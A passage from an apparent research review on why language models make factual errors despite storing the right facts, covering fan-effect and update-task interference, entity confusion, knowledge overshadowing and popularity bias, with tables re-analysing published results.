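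The control is incomplete because those probes were small neural networks. If wrong answers tend to be longer, such a network can learn that "False" is more likely to be right after a long answer and "True" after a short one. A linear probe cannot combine answer length and label in this way unless the model has already combined them. The linear method that did best on TriviaQA still scored 0.63 to 0.70 on HaluEval and 0.56 to 0.66 on PopQA. So some signal of correctness seems to survive, but it is weak.

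The signal that probes detect in a model's internal states may be specific to recalling facts. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten sets of tasks and tested them on the others. The probes rarely predicted errors better than the model's output probabilities did, unless the two tasks called for similar skills.

### Stored, but not necessarily blocked

When a model answers wrongly, it sometimes holds information that favours the right answer. The evidence is strongest when the model has produced the right answer under another prompt, and weaker when only a probe points to it. How common this is remains uncertain, because the 9% figure in *Inside-Out* depends on one probe and four relations, and nearly all of these experiments used models with at most 9 billion weights.

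Hidden states can contain both the right answer and the model's wrong choice. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained two probes on the same hidden states, one to identify the correct option and one to predict which option the model would choose. The first probe was right more often than the model, and the second often predicted the model's choice with over 90% accuracy. However, the prompt lists every option, so the experiment tests recognition, and the wrong option need not come from a stored fact.

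None of this shows that a competitor blocked the right answer. The hidden states could look the same if the fact were weakly stored or if the last layers failed to read it out. "Arctic fox" and "Pacific Ocean" look like intrusions, but Simhi and colleagues did not measure how strongly the models associate them with Greenland or the Java Trench, or test whether weakening those links would restore the right answers. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) supplies the first token of the right answer to see whether the model can finish it. This tests for a stored answer without a probe but does not alter the competitors.

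## Do more competing associations cause more errors?

The interference view predicts that errors on facts a model knows become more common as more facts compete for the same cue. Testing this requires knowing how many competitors a question has, and nobody can list everything a large model has learned about Milan, for example. Experimenters can count the competitors exactly when they write the facts into the prompt, so most of the evidence concerns in-context information, and there is much less on parametric knowledge.

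### More facts about one person

Janik (2023), in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, gave GPT-J, a model with about 6 billion weights, ten facts such as "Paul has a guitar", then other text, then the start of a sentence about what Paul has for the model to complete. Long stretches of filler that repeated the words "Humpty Dumpty" lowered accuracy slowly. Adding ten more facts in the middle of the filler lowered it further, most of all when those facts were about the same ten people, as in "Paul is a physicist". This second fact raises Paul's fan, the number of facts associated with him, from 1 to 2, even though it doesn't contradict the first fact and "physicist" is the wrong type of answer to what Paul has.

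Extra information about a person can also improve recall. When Janik expanded the fact to say that Paul's guitar was electric and that he played it in a garage band, GPT-J recalled the guitar more often, although the question mentioned none of the added details. Counting the details about Paul in the prompt would not distinguish those associated with the guitar, such as the garage band, from those that compete with it, such as his job in physics.

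Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, followed Anderson's original experiment more closely. Their prompt listed 26 sentences such as "The Nurse is in the Studio", in which each person and each place had a fan of up to 3. The model then had to complete a statement about one person and place with "present" or "absent". When the pair was not on the list, Mistral gave "absent" a lower probability if the person or the place had a higher fan. SOLAR, a model built from Mistral, showed the same pattern for the person's fan but the opposite trend for the place's fan. For pairs on the list, neither model showed a significant effect.

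In a second experiment, the prompt listed half the members of a category, such as birds, and asked whether one bird was on the list. Mistral and SOLAR were less confident that an unlisted bird was absent if it was a typical one, like a robin. Four other models, including Llama-3, showed no significant effect. Roberts and colleagues interpret this as a fan effect that comes from pretraining. But a bird's typicality is not the same as the number of facts that compete for it, and the list was still in the prompt. They analysed only cases in which the model favoured the right word, and they leave open whether the effect ever causes an error.

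Cao and colleagues found the same contrast between listed and unlisted pairs in GPT-4.1, over a much wider range of fan values. They invented names for objects and locations, so that the model could have no earlier associations with them, and gave each object and location a fan between 1 and 20. One prompt contained 980 pairs, and the test mixed these with 980 new pairs that recombined the same objects and locations. The model had to say which pairs it had studied. The last two rows of the table give the average logarithm of $P(\text{old})/P(\text{new})$, which is positive when the model gives "old" the higher probability.

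| | Fan of 1 | Fan of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Studied pairs accepted | 97.0% | 98.8% |
| New pairs wrongly accepted | 16.9% | 52.5% |
| Evidence for studied pairs | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Evidence for new pairs | −4.7 | about 0 |

Acceptance of studied pairs was so close to 100% that a small loss might not show in the first row. The evidence score has no such ceiling, and it went up. ACT-R predicts a drop, because a cue with a larger fan should pass less activation to each of its facts. Cao and colleagues think a global-matching model fits better. In such a model, a pair seems familiar in proportion to its total similarity to everything studied, so an object that appeared in twenty pairs makes any pair containing it seem more familiar.

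People show the same rise in false acceptances. In an experiment by Reder and Ross (1983), false acceptances rose from 9% at a fan of 1 to 22% at a fan of 4. Acceptance of studied facts did not consistently fall in that experiment, but in Wickelgren and Corbett's data it fell from 98% at a fan of 1 to 90% at a fan of 2.

The highest level in Cao and colleagues' design, a fan of 20, is puzzling because each level had 20 objects and 20 locations, so the 400 studied pairs should include every possible combination and leave no new ones to test. But the rise in false acceptances began at a fan of 3, where most combinations were unstudied, so the trend doesn't depend on the highest level.

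If stored facts behaved the same way, a model that has stored many people who lived in Paris, and many cities where a given writer lived, would wrongly label as true the statement that the writer lived in Paris, even if the writer never did. It would still label true statements correctly. Recall differs because the model must produce one answer, and competing associations can displace the correct one.

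### When a value keeps changing

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested recall with competitors that match the cue completely. Their prompt repeatedly assigned new values to 46 keys, so that "visual art" might be first "Pollock" and later "seascape". The model then had to report the last value of every key. As the number of values per key rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell by about the same number of percentage points with each doubling. The wrong answers were mainly earlier values of the same key, though with the most values per key, models increasingly gave values that had never appeared. Telling the models to forget the earlier values helped only slightly. People do well on such tasks, and beyond a certain point further interference hardly affects them.

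Longer prompts are generally harder for models, so Wang and Sun also kept the length constant and varied how many of the 46 keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was almost perfect with two keys and below 5% with all 46, a drop that length alone can't explain. However, this control changes the number of questions, not the number of competitors for each question. Guo and colleagues used a better control, replacing the old values with unrelated lines. Qwen2.5-7B stayed nearly perfect on these prompts but got worse as old values accumulated in prompts of the same length. GPT-4o and two models with about 70 billion weights also made errors with 64 old values, but made none on equally long prompts without old values.

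Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models a similar task but asked for either the first or the last value of each category. Asking for the first value measures retroactive interference, and asking for the last measures proactive interference. With three values per category, the models averaged 94% on both. With 300, they averaged 25% on the first value and 3% on the last. Every model did better on first values over the whole range. People usually show the opposite pattern in comparable experiments, with later learning harming earlier memories more than earlier learning harms later ones.

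Chattaraj and Raj suggest that attention in transformers favours early tokens because every later token can attend to them. If so, training can almost cancel this bias towards early values. On a score that combines accuracy across all loads and has a maximum of about 188, OpenAI's o1 got 186 for first values and 22 for last values, while Claude Opus 4.5 got 178 and 170. The bias also depends on the task. When the models in Chattaraj and Raj's study confused values at low loads, they tended to return early ones, but in Guo and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o favoured the most recent of the old values.

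Some of the errors may not come from competition. In Chattaraj and Raj's data, the model returned no value in 51% of errors about first values and 43% of errors about last values. Llama-3.2-3B scored 0% on first values when each category had three values and 76% when each had 300. Interference cannot produce that pattern, so something else, perhaps the format of the answers, must have affected some scores.

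Newer models handle simple updates well. With 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of 36 prompts even when it could reason briefly first, while GPT-5 and Gemini got all 36 right. Guo and colleagues used harder tests to make recent models fail: logs of 2,048 operations that moved items among 16 slots. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state, and Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered 18. Both got all 40 right when the prompt stated the final state. Answering from these logs requires following a long chain of dependent steps, so a wrong answer is weaker evidence of interference than an old value returned from a simple list.

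### How an old value wins

The current value is still present inside the model when it answers with an old one. Guo and colleagues trained a linear probe to read a speaker's current preference from the final hidden state in dialogues where preferences change. When the models wrongly gave an old preference, the probe still assigned the current one an average probability of 85% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 3 to 6% with randomly reassigned labels. After adjustment for prompt length, the share of Qwen's attention on old preferences was 19 percentage points higher when it failed than when it answered correctly.

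A simplified transformer with one layer shows how old values can add up. In this model, the probability of copying a value equals the attention it receives. If the current value has attention score $s_c$, the $k$ old values have scores $s_1, \dots, s_k$, and $T$ is the temperature of the attention calculation, then

$$\frac{P(\text{current})}{P(\text{any old value})} = \frac{e^{s_c/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{s_j/T}}$$

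Suppose the current value gets five times as much attention as each old one. The model copies it with a probability of 83% when there is one old value, 50% when there are five and 7% when there are 64. If the old values all differ, greedy decoding would still pick the current one every time, because no old value gets as much attention.

Strengthening a competitor increased the errors. When a dialogue repeated an old preference shortly before the question, Qwen gave an old value in 76 to 95% of cases, nearly always the one just repeated. Without the repeat, the rate was 16% in a condition where another preference had changed near the end. Because a listener might reasonably take such a repeat as a change of mind, Guo and colleagues also tested repeats that the speaker explicitly called out of date. The rate fell to 26%, so part of the original effect came from ambiguous wording. In another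 test, they kept the wording the same and only moved the outdated mention closer to the question. Qwen's rate of old answers rose from 15% to 37%, while GPT-4o gave no old answers in either position.

Raising the attention scores of the current value and lowering those of the old ones also fixed 395 of Llama-3.1-8B's 467 old-value errors, without making any correct answers wrong. But this change strengthens the target as well as weakening its competitors. A test on Pythia-160M, a very small model, comes closer to isolating the competitors' effect. Removing the attention heads that promoted old values corrected 38% of old-value errors on new examples, while removing randomly chosen heads from the same layers corrected 9%.

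The evidence on in-context information meets the standard for interference, because the model has the right value but outputs a competitor, and its output changes when an experimenter changes the relative strength of the two.

Competing items may sometimes cause errors even when attention is on the correct one. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tested 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion weights on the N-back task, in which a subject sees a sequence of items and judges whether each matches the one $N$ positions earlier. Errors were concentrated on items that matched a neighbouring position. On most of the matches the models missed, the attention heads that carry out the task were attending to the correct item, but the content of competing items then corrupted the decision. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Working Memory Interference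 in Large Language Models*, also draw a parallel with human working memory. Gong's result need not conflict with that of Guo and colleagues, because the correct item in the N-back task is always at the same distance, which attention can learn to find, whereas the latest of several updates can be anywhere.

### Why prompts are a poor model of the weights

All of these experiments test how a model selects from visible text. Each fact in a prompt has its own position and vectors, and the model uses attention to select among them. Facts stored in an MLP share weights and have no separate positions to attend to. They could compete through overlapping keys or a common subject, as the associative memory and the geometric design illustrate, but measuring changes in attention to old text cannot detect either kind of competition.

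Training also gives a model many chances to correct leakage between facts, whereas a prompt presents each fact once and the model gets no feedback before the question. Stored facts could therefore interfere less than facts in a prompt. They could also interfere more, because a model's training text contains far more facts than any prompt in these experiments.

The update task is also unusual because only the order of the values distinguishes the right answer from the wrong ones. In most factual questions, the subject and the relation identify the answer. The closest equivalent to the update task among facts stored in a model's weights is a fact that changes over time, such as a footballer's club, which texts from different years all state in the present tense.

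### Accuracy where facts are crowded

Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Meaning*, argue that any memory organised by meaning must suffer interference. Their theorem on forgetting belongs to a framework with four main assumptions:

- Retrieval ranks items by a single score, which rises with the dot product between the query and the item's vector.
- Only the part of the vector that represents meaning helps retrieval.
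- The vectors are the best possible ones within a fixed budget of information.
- Around any item, the others spread over a limited number of dimensions, so even a small neighbourhood contains some share of them.

A fifth assumption supports a separate result on false recognition. As new items arrive over time, the theorem puts the chance of retaining an item at

$$R(t) = e^{-\mu \Lambda(t)}$$

where $\mu$ is the chance that a new item lands in the old one's neighbourhood and $\Lambda(t)$ is the expected number of new items by time $t$. If $\mu$ is 0.1%, retention falls to 37% after 1,000 new items and to 0.7% after 5,000.

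The formula gives the chance that no competitor has yet landed near the old item, so it relies on the strong assumption that any competitor landing there causes the item to be lost. In the two-city example, the layer still placed B in Italy at an overlap of 0.5, although A's fact was stronger. It is also unclear whether a transformer, with its many nonlinear layers, ranks facts by a single similarity score. Barman and colleagues exclude systems that keep an exact record of what they stored, and they add that the theorem establishes only that interference exists, not how large it is.

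To measure the size of the effect, researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B the 14,267 questions in PopQA and grouped the questions by how many near neighbours each had. A near neighbour was a Wikipedia sentence whose vector had a cosine similarity above 0.4 with the question's vector.

| Near neighbours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 | 100% |
| 50 to 200 | 25.7% |
| 200 to 500 | 17.0% |
| More than 1,000 | 11.3% |

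Accuracy falls as the number of neighbours rises, as interference predicts, but the perfect score in the first row looks suspicious. PopQA includes many obscure subjects, and a model that answers at most a quarter of the questions in every other group correctly is unlikely to get a large set of questions about such subjects all right. The first group may contain only a handful of questions. Barman and colleagues do not give the group sizes or the accuracy for questions with 500 to 1,000 neighbours. Without the first row, accuracy still falls by more than half, so the trend deserves an explanation.

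Popularity could affect this result, because models answer more accurately about subjects that appear often in their training text, and the analysis does not control for this. Rarity would produce the fall in accuracy without any competition if the questions with many competing associations concern obscure people, but popularity would hide some of the interference if they concern famous ones. The type of question is another possible cause. A question about someone's occupation may resemble thousands of sentences and also be harder than one about a capital city.

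The number of neighbours measures competition only indirectly. The vectors came from BGE-large, a separate model, and the neighbours from a sample of 20,000 sentences. A neighbouring sentence may not state a fact that Qwen has learned, and two sentences that have similar BGE-large vectors may have quite different keys inside Qwen. The comparison also relies on the neighbours each question already has, whereas an experiment would add or remove competitors.

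Barman and colleagues report a rate of 69% for wrong answers that belong to the right category, and attribute this to several associations becoming active at once. But a model that guessed a plausible occupation or country would produce the same kind of answer, so this result doesn't establish that competing associations cause the errors either.

### Relations with many right answers

Some relations naturally have a large fan. For example, Germany has 16 states, and the Catholic Church has had 267 popes. In *The Canonical Order Problem*, Schrader, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) had models list all the members of 37 such sets. They scored the lists by F1, which falls when a model leaves out members or adds wrong ones. In some runs, they supplied the start of the list and the model continued it. The table gives Gemma-3 12B's average scores out of 100.

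| Start of the list | Under 15 members | 15 to 50 | Over 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing supplied | 92.5 | 89.7 | 80.9 |
| First member in the usual order | 92.2 | 87.4 | 82.6 |
| Several members in random order | 84.7 | 73.9 | 48.2 |

The size of the set made only a modest difference when the model could follow the usual order, such as alphabetical order for the German states, but a far larger one when the list started in shuffled order. Cue overload would explain this. "Pope" is a cue for 267 names, but in a list that the model has seen many times, each name is also a specific cue for the next one. Shuffling removes that specific cue, so the model is left with "Pope", which is overloaded.

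The model may instead have memorised the list as a stretch of text and hold the separate facts only weakly. Schrader and colleagues lean towards this explanation and recommend training on shuffled lists. The larger sets also differ in more than size, because stable nuclides and early popes come up less often than planets do.

When the model listed Formula 1 world champions, some of the drivers it left out ranked high among its candidates early in the list but never became the top candidate. The names that outranked them were also correct, so this competition explains missing names better than false ones.

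### Which human findings carry over

The table's middle column covers experiments in which the facts were in the model's context, and the last column covers what these studies found about facts stored in its weights.

| Finding in people | Facts in the prompt | Facts in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| More items attached to a cue make each one harder to recall | Same | Accuracy is lower where facts are crowded, but without controls |
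| A larger fan leads people to accept false combinations | Same | Untested |
| A larger fan slows recognition of studied facts | No weakening in GPT-4.1, whose evidence for these facts increased | Untested |
| Later learning usually harms earlier memories more than the reverse | Reversed in all 39 models | Untested |
| The harm from earlier items levels off | Accuracy keeps falling, in many models almost to zero | Untested |
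| A competitor's strength matters more than the number of competitors | Repeating an old value makes it the usual wrong answer, but nobody compared this with the effect of number | Untested |

### An experiment on stored facts

To fill the last column, researchers would have to train a model on invented facts, varying the fan while showing each fact equally often. None of the studies above does this. Schrader and colleagues cite a related experiment by Nagasawa and colleagues (2023), who fine-tuned models to produce single members or complete sets of one-to-many relations, but this approach would isolate the effect of the fan only if the fan varied independently of frequency. The small transformers of Ravfogel and colleagues often confused facts about the same subject, but every subject in that experiment had the same 16 relations.

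Raising a person's fan also raises how often the training text names them. If every fact appears 50 times, a person with one fact gets 50 mentions and a person with 16 facts gets 800. The model may then represent the second name better, which could hide the interference. Adding sentences that name a person without stating any tested fact can even out the mentions. The following design has 1,600 facts at each fan level and 800 mentions of every person.

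| Facts per person | People | Mentions in facts | Mentions in filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 50 | 750 |
| 2 | 800 | 100 | 700 |
| 4 | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| 8 | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| 16 | 100 | 800 | 0 |

Filler also attaches new words to a name, so a second model should learn the same facts without the filler. If the fan has the same effect in both models, neither the filler nor the number of mentions can be the cause.

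All the relations should have the same type of answer, because otherwise the question would rule out most competitors. For example, the facts could give the cities where a person was born, studied and married. Each relation and each city should be equally common at every level of fan, so that no level has easier questions or answers that are easier to guess. Training one model on all the levels keeps the total number of facts the same for each, so that a shortage of capacity isn't mistaken for an effect of fan.

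The researchers would then ask for one city at a time and record both the model's answer and the probability it gave the right one. They should do this at several points in training, because a model that has learned every fact perfectly may show interference only as a smaller margin between the right answer and its competitors, much as Anderson's subjects showed it only as a delay. They would also need a separate test of whether the model encodes the fact, such as having it complete the original sentence.

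If interference causes the errors, the right answer should become less probable as the number of cities associated with a person (the fan) grows, and wrong answers should usually be that person's other cities. With 200 cities in the experiment, a wrong answer chosen at random would match one of a person's 15 other cities 7.5% of the time, so a rate above that would be easy to detect.

A further comparison would keep the fan at 2 but show the competing fact 50 times to some models and 500 times to others. This would test whether a competitor's relative strength affects recall of facts stored in the weights, as it affects recall in people. Weakening the competing fact after training would test whether the models can then recall the city they had missed.

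If a model with plenty of capacity made no more errors as the number of facts per person increased, that would be evidence against competition among facts about one person. Facts about people with similar names or descriptions could still compete, and testing for this requires varying how similar the people are while keeping the number of facts about each person fixed.

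## Do models confuse the facts of similar entities?

If stored facts interfere with each other, a model should mix up people who share a name or fit the same description, even when it has stored the right facts about each. Most studies of these confusions don't check whether the model has stored those facts.

### Shared and nearly shared names

The early studies put the confusing material in the prompt. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024), Chiang and Lee examined biographies that models wrote with the help of retrieved documents. When several people had the same name, the models tended to combine facts about them, so a biography could fail to describe any real person even if each claim was true of someone. For *ALCUNA* (2023), Yin, Huang and Wan invented entities by altering the attributes of real ones, then tested whether models could distinguish the two. In both studies, the prompt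 introduced at least one of the confusable entities, so a wrong answer may come from misreading the prompt.

When two people have the same name, the name alone cannot identify which of them is meant. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) includes five pairs of records from the Mongol world in which different historical people have exactly the same name. Five models had to decide whether the records in each pair referred to one person. Given only the names, every model got all five pairs wrong. When the models also saw evidence from the sources, such as dates and family ties, they got 24 of the 25 decisions right, and in the remaining case the model declined to decide. The models failed with names alone because they lacked the information to tell the people apart, not because of a failure of memory.

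Nearly identical names are a better test, because the model could in principle tell them apart. When a name differs from a public figure's by one small edit, current models link it to that figure in most cases. *When the Text Is Silent* also measured whether they then borrow the figure's facts. The models labelled a person's job, age and country from short texts that gave no clue to them, such as one saying the person had recently joined a community choir. When the text used a public figure's exact name, GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the figure's real occupation 17% of the time. With a one-edit variant, it borrowed a fact in about 1% of cases, although it had linked 79% of these variants to the figure when it saw them alone. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never borrowed an occupation, age or country with either kind of name.

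So a model can detect a resemblance without transferring any facts. But the instructions made transfer unlikely, because they required the models to use only the text and allowed "cannot determine" as a label. A plain question about the person's job might produce more transfer.

### Two scientists and one decisive fact

Scientist QA, a set of 2,925 questions in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, uses scientists with different names but similar careers. The researchers took the Wikipedia-linked profiles of 9,090 scientists, removed the names, and paired scientists whose remaining attributes were most alike. For each pair, Gemini wrote a description that broadly fits both scientists and added one fact that rules out one of them.

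One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Josiah Willard Gibbs Lecture, was a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, and never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the answer is Witten. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the same model whether Einstein received the prize and whether Witten did. A model that answers both checks correctly should be able to answer the main question.

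When the only options were the two scientists' names, error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. When the prompt contained both scientists' profiles, six of the eight settings produced no errors, and the highest error rate was 3.4%. The models could therefore handle the wording of the questions, including negations such as "never received", when they did not have to recall the facts. In six of the eight settings, more than half of the errors were on questions for which the model had passed both checks.

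The problem extends beyond scientists. On a later set of 1,500 questions, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong athlete 7% of the time, the wrong musician 10% of the time and the wrong building 17% of the time.

### How many of the passes were luck?

Each check is a yes-or-no question, and a model that knows neither fact has a one in four chance of passing both by guessing. The published counts allow a rough estimate of how often this happened. Suppose a model guesses with even odds whenever it doesn't know a fact. Let $a$ be the number of questions on which it knows one fact and guesses the other, and $b$ the number on which it guesses both. The expected counts are

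$$\text{one check right} = \frac{a}{2} + \frac{b}{2}, \qquad \text{none right} = \frac{b}{4}, \qquad \text{both right by luck} = \frac{a}{2} + \frac{b}{4}$$

so the number of lucky passes equals the number of questions with one check right minus the number with none right. The same subtraction works for errors on the main question, provided that a lucky guess on a check does not change the chance of an error. For GPT-5.2 with high thinking, 133 errors came with one check right and 8 with none, which gives 125 errors after lucky passes. The table applies this to all eight settings.

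| Model and setting | Error rate | Errors | After both checks passed | Expected from luck | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 699 | 424 | 257 | 167 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 182 | 66 | 98 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 1,089 | 600 | 447 | 153 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 309 | 140 | 135 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 73 | 57 | 16 | 41 |
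| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.1% | 92 | 74 | 18 | 56 |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 344 | 198 | 122 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 300 | 159 | 125 | 34 |

On this estimate, luck could explain most of the errors that seemed to involve known facts. Outside the Gemini settings, fewer than a quarter of all errors remain unexplained, and almost none do for Claude and DeepSeek with more thinking. Most of the Gemini errors remain unexplained, but there are few of them. Some may come from descriptions that fit the wrong scientist slightly better than the right one. Supplying the profiles in the prompt would remove this flaw.

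The assumption of even odds is crude. If the failed checks reflect firm false beliefs instead of guesses, there were fewer lucky passes than the table's estimate. Models also lean towards one answer. When Claude with low thinking got exactly one check right, it had answered "no" to both 73% of the time, whereas DeepSeek without reasoning had answered "yes" to both 74% of the time. A model that says "no" whenever it lacks a fact can't pass both checks on a pair it knows nothing about, because one of the right answers is always "yes". But it will pass both if it knows who won the prize, because it says "no" for the other scientist by default. Repeating each check several times, or asking an open question about which prizes a scientist won, would show how many passes reflected knowledge.

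Failing a check does not prove that a model doesn't know the fact either. When a model got one check right and one wrong, those answers gave it no basis for choosing, yet it chose the right scientist in 59 to 81% of these cases. Something else must have helped, perhaps the rest of the description or a fact that the yes-or-no question failed to bring out.

### Retrieval or comparison?

Even if a model really passes both checks, that doesn't show why it then gets the main question wrong. The main question includes the right name, so it tests recognition. To answer it, the model has to retrieve a fact about each scientist, compare both facts with the description, and choose between the two. A model could retrieve both facts and still choose the wrong scientist.

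Models make errors of this kind when they compare numbers. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer. They also asked for each river's length separately. Choosing the river with the greater stated length would have been right more often than the models' direct comparisons were. The order of the names affected the answers more than the other surface cues did. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the correct river was in the position it tended to choose.

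Errors caused by a model's preference for a position in the prompt are not retrieval interference, because that preference is not a stored fact. Scientist QA puts the names in random order, so such a preference doesn't systematically favour the wrong scientist, but it can still cause errors.

Thinking improved the Qwen3 models' comparisons by 5 to 9 percentage points, but their choices still sometimes contradicted their own numbers. In many of the reasoning texts that Lehmann and colleagues read, the model seemed to choose first and then give numbers only to justify its choice.

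The near-perfect scores with profiles show that models can compare facts given in the prompt. Comparing facts recalled from the weights may be harder, especially for a model that answers without first writing the facts down, so the remaining Scientist QA errors in the table are only possible cases of interference. The researchers describe their evidence as behavioural, and they did not measure how strongly any model links the wrong scientist to the description.

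### When one condition drowns out another

A question can also lead to the wrong person because the model responds to only part of it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, asked OLMo-7B for outstanding female AI scientists. Its list included Fei-Fei Li, but also Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. They call this knowledge overshadowing. A prompt contains a common condition $A$ and a rarer condition $B$, and the model answers almost as if $B$ were absent:

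$$P(y \mid A, B) \approx P(y \mid A)$$

OLMo's training text is public, so researchers could count how often the conditions occurred together in it. For AI scientists, the count was 431 for men and 0 for women. The model may simply have known too few women who met the conditions.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts to control what the models had seen. Many training questions shared most of their words and had the same answer, while a few differed in a detail and had another answer. They then asked the rarer questions and measured how often the model gave the common answer. The relative hallucination rate $R$ is this frequency divided by how often the model gave that answer to the common questions, where it was correct. When the ratio of common to rare examples increased from 10:1 to 100:1, Llama-2-7B's $R$ rose from 46% to 71% for questions about when an event happened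 and from 73% to 83% for questions containing a "not".

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, turned the pattern into a formula. They trained models from scratch on strings of random tokens, so that no earlier knowledge could interfere, and varied one of three quantities at a time:

- $P$, the relative popularity, is the number of common examples divided by the number of rare ones. It ranged from 2 to 100.
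- $L$, the relative length, is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the detail that distinguishes it. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the detail "singer" is one token of seven, so $L$ is 7. This prompt produced the answer Kim Jong Un.
- $S$ is the size of the model, from 160 million to 13 billion weights.

In each case the rate rose in a straight line with the logarithm:

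$$R(P) = \alpha \log \frac{P}{P_c}, \qquad R(L) = \beta \log \frac{L}{L_c}, \qquad R(S) = \gamma \log \frac{S}{S_c}$$

The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Under this law, going from 10 to 100 common examples per rare one adds as many errors as going from 1 to 10. Lines fitted to the results for random strings predicted the rates of models fine-tuned on ordinary language with an average relative error of 8%. The law cannot hold at every ratio, because a rate cannot exceed 100%. In the 2024 experiments with random tokens, Llama-2-7B had already reached 100% at a ratio of 100 to 1.

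Zhang and colleagues explain the law as over-generalisation. They prove a bound on a model's error on the common facts, and the bound tightens as $P$ and $L$ grow. Since it covers only the common facts, it does not show that errors on the rare ones must increase.

### Did the models ever learn the rarer fact?

A model that never learned the rare fact would also give the common answer as its best guess, so the rate $R$ cannot distinguish missing facts from interference.

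Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, tracked the effect during training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, using the same kind of random-token data. In many runs, the relative rate rose to nearly 100% early on and then fell to 0%. Common examples account for most of the training error at first, so the model mostly learns those. The rare examples then make up much of the remaining error, and the model learns them too.

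Larger models began to overshadow earlier but also recovered sooner, so whether a larger model looks worse, as the law predicts, depends on when training stops. Recovery was also faster when the ratio of common to rare examples was higher, partly because the total amount of data was fixed, which left fewer rare facts to learn. Huang and colleagues suggest that the effect persists in large pretrained models because those models never finish learning their rare facts. This explanation is close to the view that models make these errors because the fact is missing or weak.

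The two explanations overlap while a fact is partly learned, because a weakly stored fact can lose to a stronger one, as in the two-city example. A method that weakens the common condition's influence could show whether a model is in that state, and contrastive decoding does this while the model answers. The version in Zhang and colleagues, CoDA, deletes words from the prompt one at a time to find a word whose removal barely changes the predictions. If $X$ is the full prompt and $X'$ the prompt without the ignored word, it then scores each plausible next token $y$ by

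$$\log P(y \mid X) - \log P(y \mid X')$$

One of their prompts asks for a famous African researcher in machine learning, and a Qwen model answered Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian. Suppose the model gives Bengio a probability of 50% and a suitable African researcher 10% with the full prompt, but 70% and 2% without the word "African". Bengio's score is $\ln(0.5/0.7) \approx -0.34$ and the other researcher's is $\ln(0.1/0.02) \approx 1.61$, so the answer changes to the African researcher.

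CoDA raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 22% to 50% on a synthetic test of overshadowing, and Llama-2-7B-chat's from 41% to 65% on questions about the time of an event. Removing the common condition's influence would not make a model more likely to answer correctly if it had stored nothing about the rare facts. Some of the errors therefore concerned facts that the weights held at least weakly. This is the best evidence for interference in the work on overshadowing. CoDA also improved scores on MemoTrap and NQ-Swap, but in those tests the prompt conflicts with what the model has stored, so the gains concern information in the prompt rather than stored facts.

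### Famous options in multiple-choice questions

Overshadowing suggests that popular answers displace unpopular ones, and a multiple-choice study reaches the same conclusion. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) kept each question and its right answer fixed and changed only the popularity of the three wrong options, measured by Wikipedia page views. The table gives the percentage of right answers on questions from the MuSiQue collection.

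| Model | Random wrong options | All more popular than the right answer | All less popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9 | 45.5 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0 | 42.0 | 41.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2 | 31.1 | 30.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3 | 33.6 | 31.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8 | 55.4 | 64.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1 | 58.7 | 67.3 |

For the four small models, making the wrong options popular barely changed accuracy or slightly raised it. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that world-famous names can be easy to rule out when they have little to do with the question. But the two larger models lost 6 to 7 points when all the wrong options were popular, which is the study's clearest sign of a bias towards famous names.

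Its more dramatic figures are less informative because they come from a condition in which every wrong option is more popular than the right one. Every error there is a choice of something more popular, so the strong correlation between popularity and error follows from the design. The proposed remedy, which divides out a popularity effect, raised accuracy by as much as 54 points, but part of that gain may also follow from the design, since always choosing the least popular option would score 100% in this condition.

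They also tried to separate bias from ignorance by having five small models answer the questions without options, then giving each model the questions it had got right with popular wrong options added. The models chose correctly only 52% of the time. They often failed to use an answer they had just produced, but without scores on the same questions with unpopular options, this failure can't be attributed to popularity. Gemma-2-9B got only 33.5% of its known questions right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so it may have had trouble with the lettered format.

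About 29% of the errors with popular options were on questions that the same model answered correctly with unpopular ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that guessed blindly both times would produce about 25%.

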